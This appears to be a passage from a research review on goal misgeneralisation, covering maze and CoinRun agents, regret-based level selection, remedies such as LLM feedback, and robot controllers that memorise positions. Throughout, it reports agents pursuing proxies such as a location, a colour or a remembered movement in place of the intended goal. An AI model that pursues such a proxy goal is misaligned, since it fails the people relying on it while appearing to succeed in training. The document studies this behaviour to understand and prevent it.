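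Psychologists use a similar choice to study how children learn words. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, adapted it for an agent in a simulated room. The agent received a one-word instruction and earned a reward for bumping into the matching object. The nonsense word "dax", for example, always referred to a black pencil, and no other word involved pencils or the colour black. In the test, the agent received the word "dax" and chose between a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour, while one that had instead learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose by shape.

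### A yellow gem or a red line?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the Procgen maze to reach a yellow diagonal line, which replaced the cheese and appeared at random places. They then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. They concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape. This counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines.

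With 102 cases, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the result is clearly not an even split. But Procgen mazes have no alternative routes, so one object sometimes blocks the way to the other. Langosco and colleagues left out cases in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They do not mention leaving out the opposite case, in which the gem lay on the only route to the red line. An agent heading for the red line would have reached the gem first in those mazes, so if they were included, the 89% is somewhat too high.

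### Could the agent see both objects?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a more serious problem when they tried to reproduce the result (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Each object that survived consisted of one to four coloured pixels.

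An agent with no preference would therefore reach the gem more often than the line. Suppose it goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random when it can see both or neither. If the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, the agent chooses the gem in

½ + (0.80 − 0.50) / 2 = 65%

of levels. This holds whether or not the two objects tend to vanish in the same levels. The observed 89% is still well above 65%, so visibility probably does not explain the whole result, but 65% is a fairer comparison than 50%.

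The yellow line must often have been invisible in training too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine for those levels, such as following the left-hand wall. Such a routine could lead it to either object in the test. The colours were also imperfect, since the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

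Before interpreting a choice, a tester should check that the agent can perceive both objects. A simple check is to draw each test level with and without each object and compare the shrunken images the agent receives. If the images are identical, the agent cannot see the object, and its choice in that level is not evidence of a preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided the problem by building a simpler maze. It was always 5 by 5 squares, so the objects stayed visible, and it had no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

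In such a small maze, an agent often steps on one object on its way to the other. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that always heads for the line would therefore reach it first in only about 80% of levels, so they treated 80% as a full preference. This is the two-object version of a chance baseline. If an agent heads for the line in a fraction q of levels and for the other object in the rest, then

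observed = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = (observed − 0.2) / 0.6

An observed rate of 65% would mean that the agent headed for the line in about 75% of levels. A rate well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw this in some agents they had trained on a red line and then offered a blue or green line as the alternative. They suggest that these agents may have mistaken the unfamiliar lines for walls.

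A rate of 50% is ambiguous, because an agent moving at random would also reach each object first about half the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore recorded how long the agents took. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random one needed 96.

### A colour or a colour channel?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the training seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. An agent that pursued only the colour yellow would have chosen the gem both times.

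Their explanation is based on how computers store pictures. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both. The table shows which test objects, like the yellow line, look bright in the grid an agent has learned to use.

| Grid the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
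|---|---|---|
| Red | Both | Only the gem |
| Green | Only the gem | Both |

An agent that uses the green grid will choose the gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour. When the line is green, both objects are bright in that grid. If the agent then chooses the line, it seems to prefer shape, even though it hasn't changed between the two tests.

The mazes' textured backgrounds were not equally bright in the three grids, which may have made the green grid more useful to most agents. To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When agents chose between a red and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect of agents that used both grids.

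The explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, an agent's preference between a green and a red line should largely predict its preference between the yellow gem and a red line, but in a regression the first accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

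An experiment with red lines on black backgrounds is harder to explain. Only the red grid contains such a line, so agents had to use that grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to choose a yellow line over a red gem because of its shape, but the agents split roughly evenly, which the researchers do not explain. Some agents may have avoided the yellow line because it contains green, since agents trained on red lines also seemed to avoid green ones.

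### How many agents does a test need?

The 100 agents trained on black backgrounds with the same procedure could all find a yellow line, but some then preferred red lines and others green ones. With 1,000 test levels, the standard error for one agent's preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one agent could measure its preference precisely and still find the opposite preference after retraining with another seed.

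Testing a single agent for longer would not help. Suppose a researcher trains m agents and tests each in n episodes. If σ_b is the spread between agents' true preferences and σ_w is the spread of single choices around an agent's own preference, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (mn))

If σ_b were 0.3 (an invented figure), testing one agent in 10,000 episodes would give a standard error of about 30 percentage points for the training method. Testing 20 agents in 500 episodes each would take the same number of episodes and reduce the standard error to about 7 points. The unit of replication for a claim about a training method is therefore the training run, not the episode.

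Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a single rat in a maze and the algorithm that produced it to the rat's subspecies. Watching one rat run the maze many times is not enough to describe its subspecies. The 102 in the yellow-gem experiment is the number of choices, not agents. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several training seeds. That fits the later results, in which most seeds lead to a preference for the gem over a red line, but the same few agents might well have differed in their choices if the line had been green.

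Differences between training runs may not show up until the test. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing a network's starting weights or the order of its training data did not affect accuracy on familiar data, but often shifted accuracy on unfamiliar data by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, found that retraining a model changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same model.

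The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour of interest is. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of runs failed badly. Ten runs would miss this failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), making the algorithm look better and steadier than it is. Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 runs for an accurate average. *CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement-learning benchmarks, reports a similar problem on two of its tasks, where the first three runs agreed closely but the next 17 contradicted them.

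Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each one 11 different choices between two objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Some odd results will occur by luck in so large a search, and the researchers dismiss one of theirs for this reason, but sampling error cannot produce a strong preference over 1,000 levels. If one run in 512 produces an agent with such a preference, ten runs have a 2% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 1,500 runs.

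Testers should also report each agent's result, not just the average. If half the agents always choose red and the rest always choose green, the average is 50% red, even though no agent chooses red half the time.

### Ranking 24 objects

A single choice between two objects shows only which one the agent prefers. Brown and Young offered their agents every pair from a set of 24 objects, which let the researchers check whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another.

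The mazes had 8 by 8 squares, each drawn with 16 by 16 pixels so that the agents could see an object's shape. The training objects were crosses, plus signs, diamonds and rings in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies of them on a second object to produce another 96. They trained further agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. For the test, they added green and two new shapes, which made 276 possible pairs of objects. They tested each agent on every pair for 100 episodes and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

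They then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

This assumption is demanding because the odds for some pairs determine the odds for others. If an agent chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1 and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, it must choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Training had rewarded the agents for reaching one object at a time, so it did not require them to choose consistently between other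 objects. This result does not establish whether consistent preferences amount to values.

On average, shape affected the choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But this pattern did not hold for every agent. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects, and diamonds had little effect on its choices.

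Agents kept some of their first preferences after retraining. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red and much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

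### Predicting choices from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history, without looking at the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value v to the agent is

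v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers that is the same for all agents. It describes how strongly training on each feature affects the agent's response to that feature and to the others. The probability of reaching object a when object b is also present is

P(a) = e^(vₐ) / (e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object.

The simulated training adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach the rewarded object g. A term with weight τ favours some randomness and stops the object's value from rising for ever. With no other object in the maze, the value of g settles at 1/τ, and the value of any other object x changes to

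v_new(x) = v_old(x) + [1/τ − v_old(g)] × k(x, g) / k(g, g)

Here k(x, g) = φₓ · SSᵀφ_g measures how similar x and g appear to the agent. Training on g therefore raises the value of objects similar to g the most. The effect is smaller if g already had a high value when training began.

The fitted numbers show how this works. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value of the rewarded object rises to about 1.43. Starting from zero for simplicity, the formula gives these values after training on one object:

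| Training object | Object with the same shape | Object with the same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross, 0.90 | Red ring, 0.35 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond, 0.60 | Red ring, 0.68 |

An agent trained on the red cross should choose by shape, and one trained on the red diamond should lean slightly towards colour. The formula also explains why the agent learns less from a second object with a familiar feature. After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, so training on it adds only 0.83 instead of 1.43. The blue cross then has a value of 0.28 rather than 0.90. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has already learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

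Brown and Young compared the method with simpler ones. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, and zero would be perfect.

| Method | Loss when fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Only the last training stage counts | 0.204 | 0.264 |
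| Both stages count, but not their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 | Not applicable |

The second column of results is the harder test, because the method had to predict the effect of retraining without any data from retrained agents. It still did much better than a method that used only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the loss was 0.153, almost the same as in the full fit, so the method was not just overfitting. The order of the stages mattered little overall, but it had clear effects when the two objects shared a feature.

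With all agents included in the fit, the method identified the object chosen more often in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. That figure fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young considered only the relative rates of the two objects and ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither. Part of the method's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue either object.

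The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that having many related training histories serves a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages that draw on many agents, such as the overall effect of shape. It is less convincing for individual cases, such as the blue diamond followed by the cross, because another seed might have given a different result. Seeds may also account for some of the remaining error, since no method can predict random variation between runs from an agent's training history.

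### Why do the studies disagree about colour and shape?

Brown and Young attribute the effect of shape to the convolutional networks in their agents, which detect small local patterns in a picture. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet matched objects by shape rather than colour in 68% of cases on one set of images and 97% on another. But Hill and colleagues' agent also had a convolutional network, and it preferred colour after balanced training. Hill and colleagues argue that the preference for shape came from ImageNet itself, which has many more categories based on shape than on colour. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) also provides evidence against the type of network being the main cause, since all three types it tested on images of simple shapes relied on colour far more than on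 any other feature.

The size of the objects in the picture probably matters more. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data, which are often colours or backgrounds. An object that occupies one to four pixels, as in many of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, has a colour but hardly any shape. Brown and Young's objects were large enough that changing their shape would alter many pixels.

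Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze. The agents' choices there depended on the colours in the test, and many apparently followed colour when the line was red and shape when it was green. In Brown and Young's experiment, the choice depended on whether the training object was a cross or a diamond. "Colour" and "shape" are broad labels, and an agent's response to one pair of objects may not carry over to another.

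Abdel Sadek and colleagues show the effect of encoding without using colours or shapes. Their mouse received the positions of objects as separate grids of zeros and ones, so the cheese and the dish differed only in how many grids showed each. With one grid per object, the mouse learned to go to the cheese even when only a small share of training levels separated it from the dish. With extra copies of the dish's grid, mice given standard training were much more likely to go to the dish.

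To support a general claim that a training method favours shape over colour, an experiment would need many combinations of colour and shape, and many seeds for each combination. Brown and Young's experiment had many combinations and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's had many seeds, but neither had both.

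## What changes in training make agents follow the object?

Agents can learn to follow an object if its position varies during training, and a little variation is sometimes enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, changing only how often the coin appeared at a random spot. Agents ran past moved coins far less often in the test when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced this further.

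This result is surprising because these agents would have lost very little reward by always running right. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested collected about 59% of moved coins while apparently ignoring them. At that rate, an agent that always ran right would miss 41% of the coins in the 2% of levels where they were moved, or about 0.8% of the total reward.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin a shorter distance but in more levels. They placed it at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, so it lay short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. After training, the agents collected coins anywhere in the level. They didn't learn the narrower rule of running to the last fifth of the level and only then looking for a coin, though it would have earned the same reward in training.

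The maze needed much more variation in where the cheese was placed. During training, Langosco's team placed it in a region around the top right corner, which they widened from 1 to 16 squares. As the region grew, the mouse found cheese elsewhere more often, but it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

The difference may come partly from what the agents see. The CoinRun picture is centred on the agent, so a coin near the end of the level looks much like a coin in the middle. The maze picture shows the whole maze, so the mouse can easily treat cheese near the corner differently from cheese elsewhere. The experiments did not test this explanation.

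Varied training can also remove proxies unrelated to position. The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone had trained on 25-step episodes. When Shah's team trained agents on 100-step episodes, the agents encountered stretches without monsters, and in 200-step tests they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training had to include situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour, but it did not have to match the test conditions.

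### Why average reward permits the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how rare distinguishing levels can be before training stops working. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can lose more than C of the true reward. Let α be the share of these levels in training and β their larger share in the test. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels. Real training stops a little short of that, so suppose it finds some policy within ε of the best average. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy π is optimal for the proxy in the test and also satisfies

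V^R(π; test) < max V^R(test) − βC

The proof constructs this policy so that it pursues the proxy in every level, losing more than C in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others. It can lose at most 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the permitted error. In the test, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels and 100% of test levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible return in training. If the training method only gets within 1% of the best possible return, it may produce this mouse, which then fails nearly every test level.

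The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Other policies are also within ε of the best average, including one that always goes to the cheese. Which one training produces depends on the network, the algorithm and how the game presents the objects. No one knows ε in advance for a real training run, so a designer can't use the theorem to work out whether 1% or 10% is enough.

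### Why worst-case regret does not

The alternative is to minimise the agent's largest shortfall instead of its average one. The shortfall in a level θ is called regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own:

G^R(π; θ) = max V^R(θ) − V^R(π; θ)

In the researchers' mazes, cheese that the mouse reaches after d steps is worth 0.999^(d−1). If the cheese is 10 steps away, the best return is about 0.991. A mouse that wanders and takes 20 steps gets 0.981, so its regret is 0.01. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is 0.991. These figures don't depend on how rare the level is.

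The second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable satisfies

V^R(π; test) ≥ max V^R(test) − ε

This holds for every mix of test levels drawn from the set that training could have used. When the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε over any mix. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best return on every possible mix must have a regret of at most ε in each level.

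The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun. Suppose a coin lies behind one of two identical doors. No policy can choose correctly every time, so some regret is unavoidable. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret below that amount in other levels, so the bound on its test return is looser.

Training on the levels with the lowest return doesn't achieve the same thing, because it can select levels where walls seal off the cheese and no mouse can earn anything. When Abdel Sadek's team tried this method in the corner maze, for most training mixes about 80% of the levels it selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The mice didn't even learn to fetch cheese from the corner. Unsolvable levels have zero regret, so a search for high regret avoids them.

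### How the adversary selects levels

A program called the adversary looks for levels with high regret while the agent learns. The researchers tried two existing methods. Prioritized level replay works as follows:

1. Generate new levels from the ordinary training mix, run the agent in them without letting it learn, and estimate its regret.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret in a store of 4,096.
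3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.

ACCEL, the other method, also makes 12 small random changes to the levels it has just trained on and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting position, but never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make near-copies of a rare distinguishing level but couldn't create the first one.

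Both methods can be used without knowing what the proxy is, but they require a way to generate the unusual levels and the correct reward in those levels.

Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved in that level during training. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best return exactly, which in the corner maze requires only the length of the shortest path to the cheese.

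### How few distinguishing levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek's team ran the experiment in three games on a 13 by 13 grid. In the first, the proxy for the cheese is the top left corner. In the second, it is a dish that is normally on the same square as the cheese, wherever the cheese is. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran 0% and 100% for comparison.

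| Game | Share at which ordinary training works | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version works at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Works at lower shares than ordinary training |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Depends heavily on how the method estimates regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination and performed well in all three games at every share above zero. Prioritized replay with the practical estimate was the least reliable regret-based method overall. The adversaries generally worked as intended, selecting distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred in the training mix.

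If each update used 256 new levels, 200 million steps of ordinary training included about 1.6 million levels. About 16 of these were distinguishing levels when the rate was 0.001%, and about 16,000 when it was 1%. Even at 1%, ordinary training in the corner maze produced mice that went to the corner.

The mice scored low because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. The same mice did well when the cheese was in the corner, and when it was elsewhere they were still good at reaching the corner.

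Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training, 80 minutes instead of 40 for each of the two cheese games. Given more time, ordinary training partly caught up in the dish game. At a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped producing mice that chose the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

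How far the cheese moves in training matters, as well as how often. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, but during testing it could be anywhere. Some regret-based methods still produced mice that found it, while ordinary training scored poorly for every size of region.

When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries had none to select. The exception was a version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese when it changed a level. It succeeded only by creating distinguishing levels itself, so its success does not show that agents can learn the intended goal without them.

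Results from the corner maze and CoinRun seem to conflict on how much variety is enough. A mouse that goes to the corner in a 1% mix loses about 0.9% of the total reward, roughly what an agent that runs right would lose in CoinRun when 2% of coins are random. Yet ordinary training failed in the maze and largely succeeded in CoinRun, with similar networks and the same learning algorithm, so the reward lost by following the proxy can't be the only thing that matters. One plausible reason is that a CoinRun agent running right bumps into many of the moved coins and gets rewards it can learn from, while a mouse on its way to the corner can easily miss the cheese.

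### When the adversary misjudges keys and chests

In keys and chests, a mouse earns a point for each chest it opens with a key. The usual training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse can use every key it finds. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so any keys beyond the third are useless. Langosco's team, who built the original version, suggest that agents may learn to pursue keys partly because they find keys more often than they open chests.

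Here the two goals are harder to separate than in the other games, because a mouse that collects too many keys may still open every chest, just later. Suppose the best route opens three chests after 10, 20 and 30 steps, and a key-collecting mouse opens them after 60, 80 and 100. With the same discount as before, the returns are 2.94 and 2.77, so the regret is only 0.17. It would be much larger if time ran out before the mouse had opened all three.

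The practical estimate can miss even this difference, because it compares the mouse's latest return with the best one the mouse has ever achieved in that level. If the mouse has always collected the spare keys first, the two returns are similar and the estimated regret is close to zero. Chests are scarce in these levels, so the mouse is unlikely to discover a better route by luck. The adversary then discards the levels that would have corrected the mouse.

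ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. This seems to be because ACCEL copies and alters levels, so it made more of the ones that the faulty estimate favoured.

With exact regret, ACCEL worked well again, but the calculation was long even for this small game. There are 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten plentiful objects, 6 orders for the three scarce ones, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it needs one. That makes 21,600 sequences to compare for each level. Designers of more realistic tasks could rarely calculate the best possible return, so the experiments with exact regret show what ACCEL could achieve with better estimates than are available now.

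### A map of 122 cheese positions

An average score can hide failures that occur only when the cheese is in certain squares. To look for these, Abdel Sadek's team made 122 copies of one corner maze, with the same walls and starting square for the mouse but the cheese in a different square each time. They ran each trained mouse for 512 steps in every copy and coloured the cheese's square by the mouse's average return.

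After ordinary training with few distinguishing levels, the mouse collected the cheese in only a limited part of the map. That part generally grew as the share of distinguishing levels rose or the training method became more advanced. Some mice that did well over most of the map still had blind spots, isolated positions where they failed to collect the cheese. The second theorem rules out blind spots for a policy with near-zero worst-case regret, so the training methods had not fully achieved that aim.

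Each map shows one mouse in one maze, so it doesn't describe the training method as a whole. Each mouse comes from the first of eight training seeds, and another seed might have blind spots elsewhere. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so a mouse that never finds the cheese gets only four attempts per square. Four attempts are enough to find a consistent failure but too few to measure a success rate precisely.

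### Remedies that leave the object in place

Designers can't always vary the object's position in training, or may not know that position is the problem. Two studies from 2024 tried other remedies and tested them by moving the object.

Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain, but most of its requests came too late, at the far wall. They therefore also tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that had learned what normal training levels look like, hoping it would react to a coin in an unusual place. The detector was only slightly better than the uncertainty-based rules when it was given the raw picture, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when it was given the agent's internal features, but still no better than asking at random moments, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

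Random requests probably worked well because many came early, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin. The higher scores therefore show that the expert helped, not that the agent had learned to pursue coins or to recognise when it was going wrong.

The same group's much larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control across 19 tasks, including games, grid worlds and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than 3 tasks, and asking for help at random was again among the strongest. To set an upper limit on performance, the researchers also trained controllers directly on the test conditions. In 15 tasks, these controllers did better when they could see the task itself than when they received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This fits the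 earlier finding that a CoinRun agent's features contain little about the coin. However, the study's CoinRun levels changed in difficulty between training and test, so its results are about asking for help in general rather than about moved coins.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 to correct a mouse in the Procgen maze. They trained the mouse with the cheese near the top right corner, then paused two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 descriptions of the mouse's routes. GPT-4 generated ways the training might fail. In 80% of queries, its output included the problem that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.

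The researchers next ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and asked GPT-4 which route it preferred in each of about 1,800 pairs. They then trained a reward model, a network that predicts these preferences. It replaced the game's reward for the last third of training, while the cheese stayed near the corner.

When tested with the cheese placed anywhere, this mouse scored higher than an ordinarily trained one for seven of the ten training region sizes, and about the same for the other three. The improvement was greatest at size 4 and absent at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same square and the mouse could not learn to tell the cheese from the corner. The study appears to compare only one pair of mice for each size, so any single difference could be due to the training seed, but seven differences in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

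GPT-4 was useful even though it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. It judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a given route reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for attempts to supervise agents with models that can't do the task well themselves.

The remedy did not leave placement entirely alone, though. The reward model learned from routes in mazes with moved cheese, so information about those mazes reached the mouse indirectly. The methods tested on moved objects differ a good deal in how much of this information they use, which makes their scores hard to compare:

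| Method | What it uses from situations with a moved object |
|---|---|
| Random coins in 2% of levels (Langosco and colleagues) | Practice with the true reward |
| Regret-based training (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Practice with the true reward, concentrated on levels where the agent does badly |
| ACE (Armstrong and colleagues) | Practice without the true reward, and one human choice between two goals |
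| Language-model feedback (Nait El Barj and Sautory) | GPT-4's opinion of the agent's routes |
| Asking for help when uncertain (Trinh and colleagues) | No practice, but an expert trained on moved coins helps during the test |

### What varied training does to the test

Once training includes randomly placed coins, a moved coin in the test is no longer a new kind of situation for the agent. Langosco's team note that their agents saw the test conditions during training only in the random-coin experiment. A high score after such training shows that the agent learned to handle moved coins, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a change it has not met.

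Agents trained with varied placement can still learn to follow a proxy other than position. Suppose the coins in CoinRun appear at random places but are always yellow, and nothing else in the level is. An agent that goes to anything yellow will collect every coin, and moving the coins again won't reveal that it is following their colour. The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line had also trained with a randomly placed object.

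Regret-based training has the same limit. Its guarantee against goal misgeneralization covers only the levels the adversary could have chosen. If the adversary can move the cheese but not recolour it, it can't build a level in which "go to the yellow thing" fails.

A researcher can still keep some conditions out of training and use them for the test. Shah's team trained with coins in the last fifth of the level and tested with coins elsewhere, so most of the test positions were new. A researcher can also vary position freely in training, then test with a change of colour or with the object separated from something that always lay beside it.

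How much to vary the coin's position during training depends on the purpose. If the aim is only to get an agent that collects coins, the position should vary as widely as possible. But a researcher who wants to know which goal a training method favours when two fit equally well has to leave the ambiguity in place, because with enough variation only one of the goals would still fit the training.

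## Do robots reach for an object that has been moved?

In simulated tests, most robot controllers do not reach for an object that testers have moved far from its usual spot. The arm tends to go to where the object was during training and grasp whatever is there now.

These controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of them start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text. Researchers then train the network to copy demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out the task correctly. At each recorded moment the network predicts the next movement, and training reduces the error. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, for example, minimise

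E[|a − π(o, ℓ)|]

where o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, a is the recorded movement and π(o, ℓ) is the network's prediction. Researchers call this behaviour cloning.

Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so nothing in training checks whether the soup ended up in the basket. The network learns from demonstrations instead, and these can be ambiguous in the same way as a reward. If the soup always stands in one spot, a network that learned to reach for that spot would copy the demonstrations as well as one that learned to reach for the soup. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization can also cover cases like this, where there is no reward.

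### How a high score can come from memory

The usual benchmark for these models is LIBERO, which has 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Researchers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item into a basket. In the Spatial suite, the instructions identify bowls by their position. The Goal suite has ten different tasks in one scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. Many models succeed in more than 90% of episodes.

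Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and by too little for a person to notice. A model that had memorised one movement for each task could therefore score close to 100%.

To do this, the model would also have to know which task it was facing. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe two cues that would tell it:

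H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0

H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the model knows the instruction ℓ or the scene s. H(T | ℓ) and H(T | s) are both close to zero because each instruction belongs to only one task and, except in the Goal suite, each arrangement of objects does too. A model could use either cue to select a familiar movement without finding the object.

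More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues trained models on between 25% and 100% of the original data. In every case, the success rate when objects were swapped or the task changed was at least 34 percentage points lower than on the original tasks.

### What happens when testers swap the objects

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to test for this kind of memorisation. It changes one aspect of a task at a time, such as the objects' appearance, their positions or the wording of the instruction. When the objects' positions were changed in the Goal suite, the models OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes.

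Other tests made more drastic changes to a task in which the arm fetches a bottle of salad dressing. When a can of alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the arm picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed, the arm reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper on air. It also fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was just "xxx". These are single demonstrations, so they do not show how often each error occurs.

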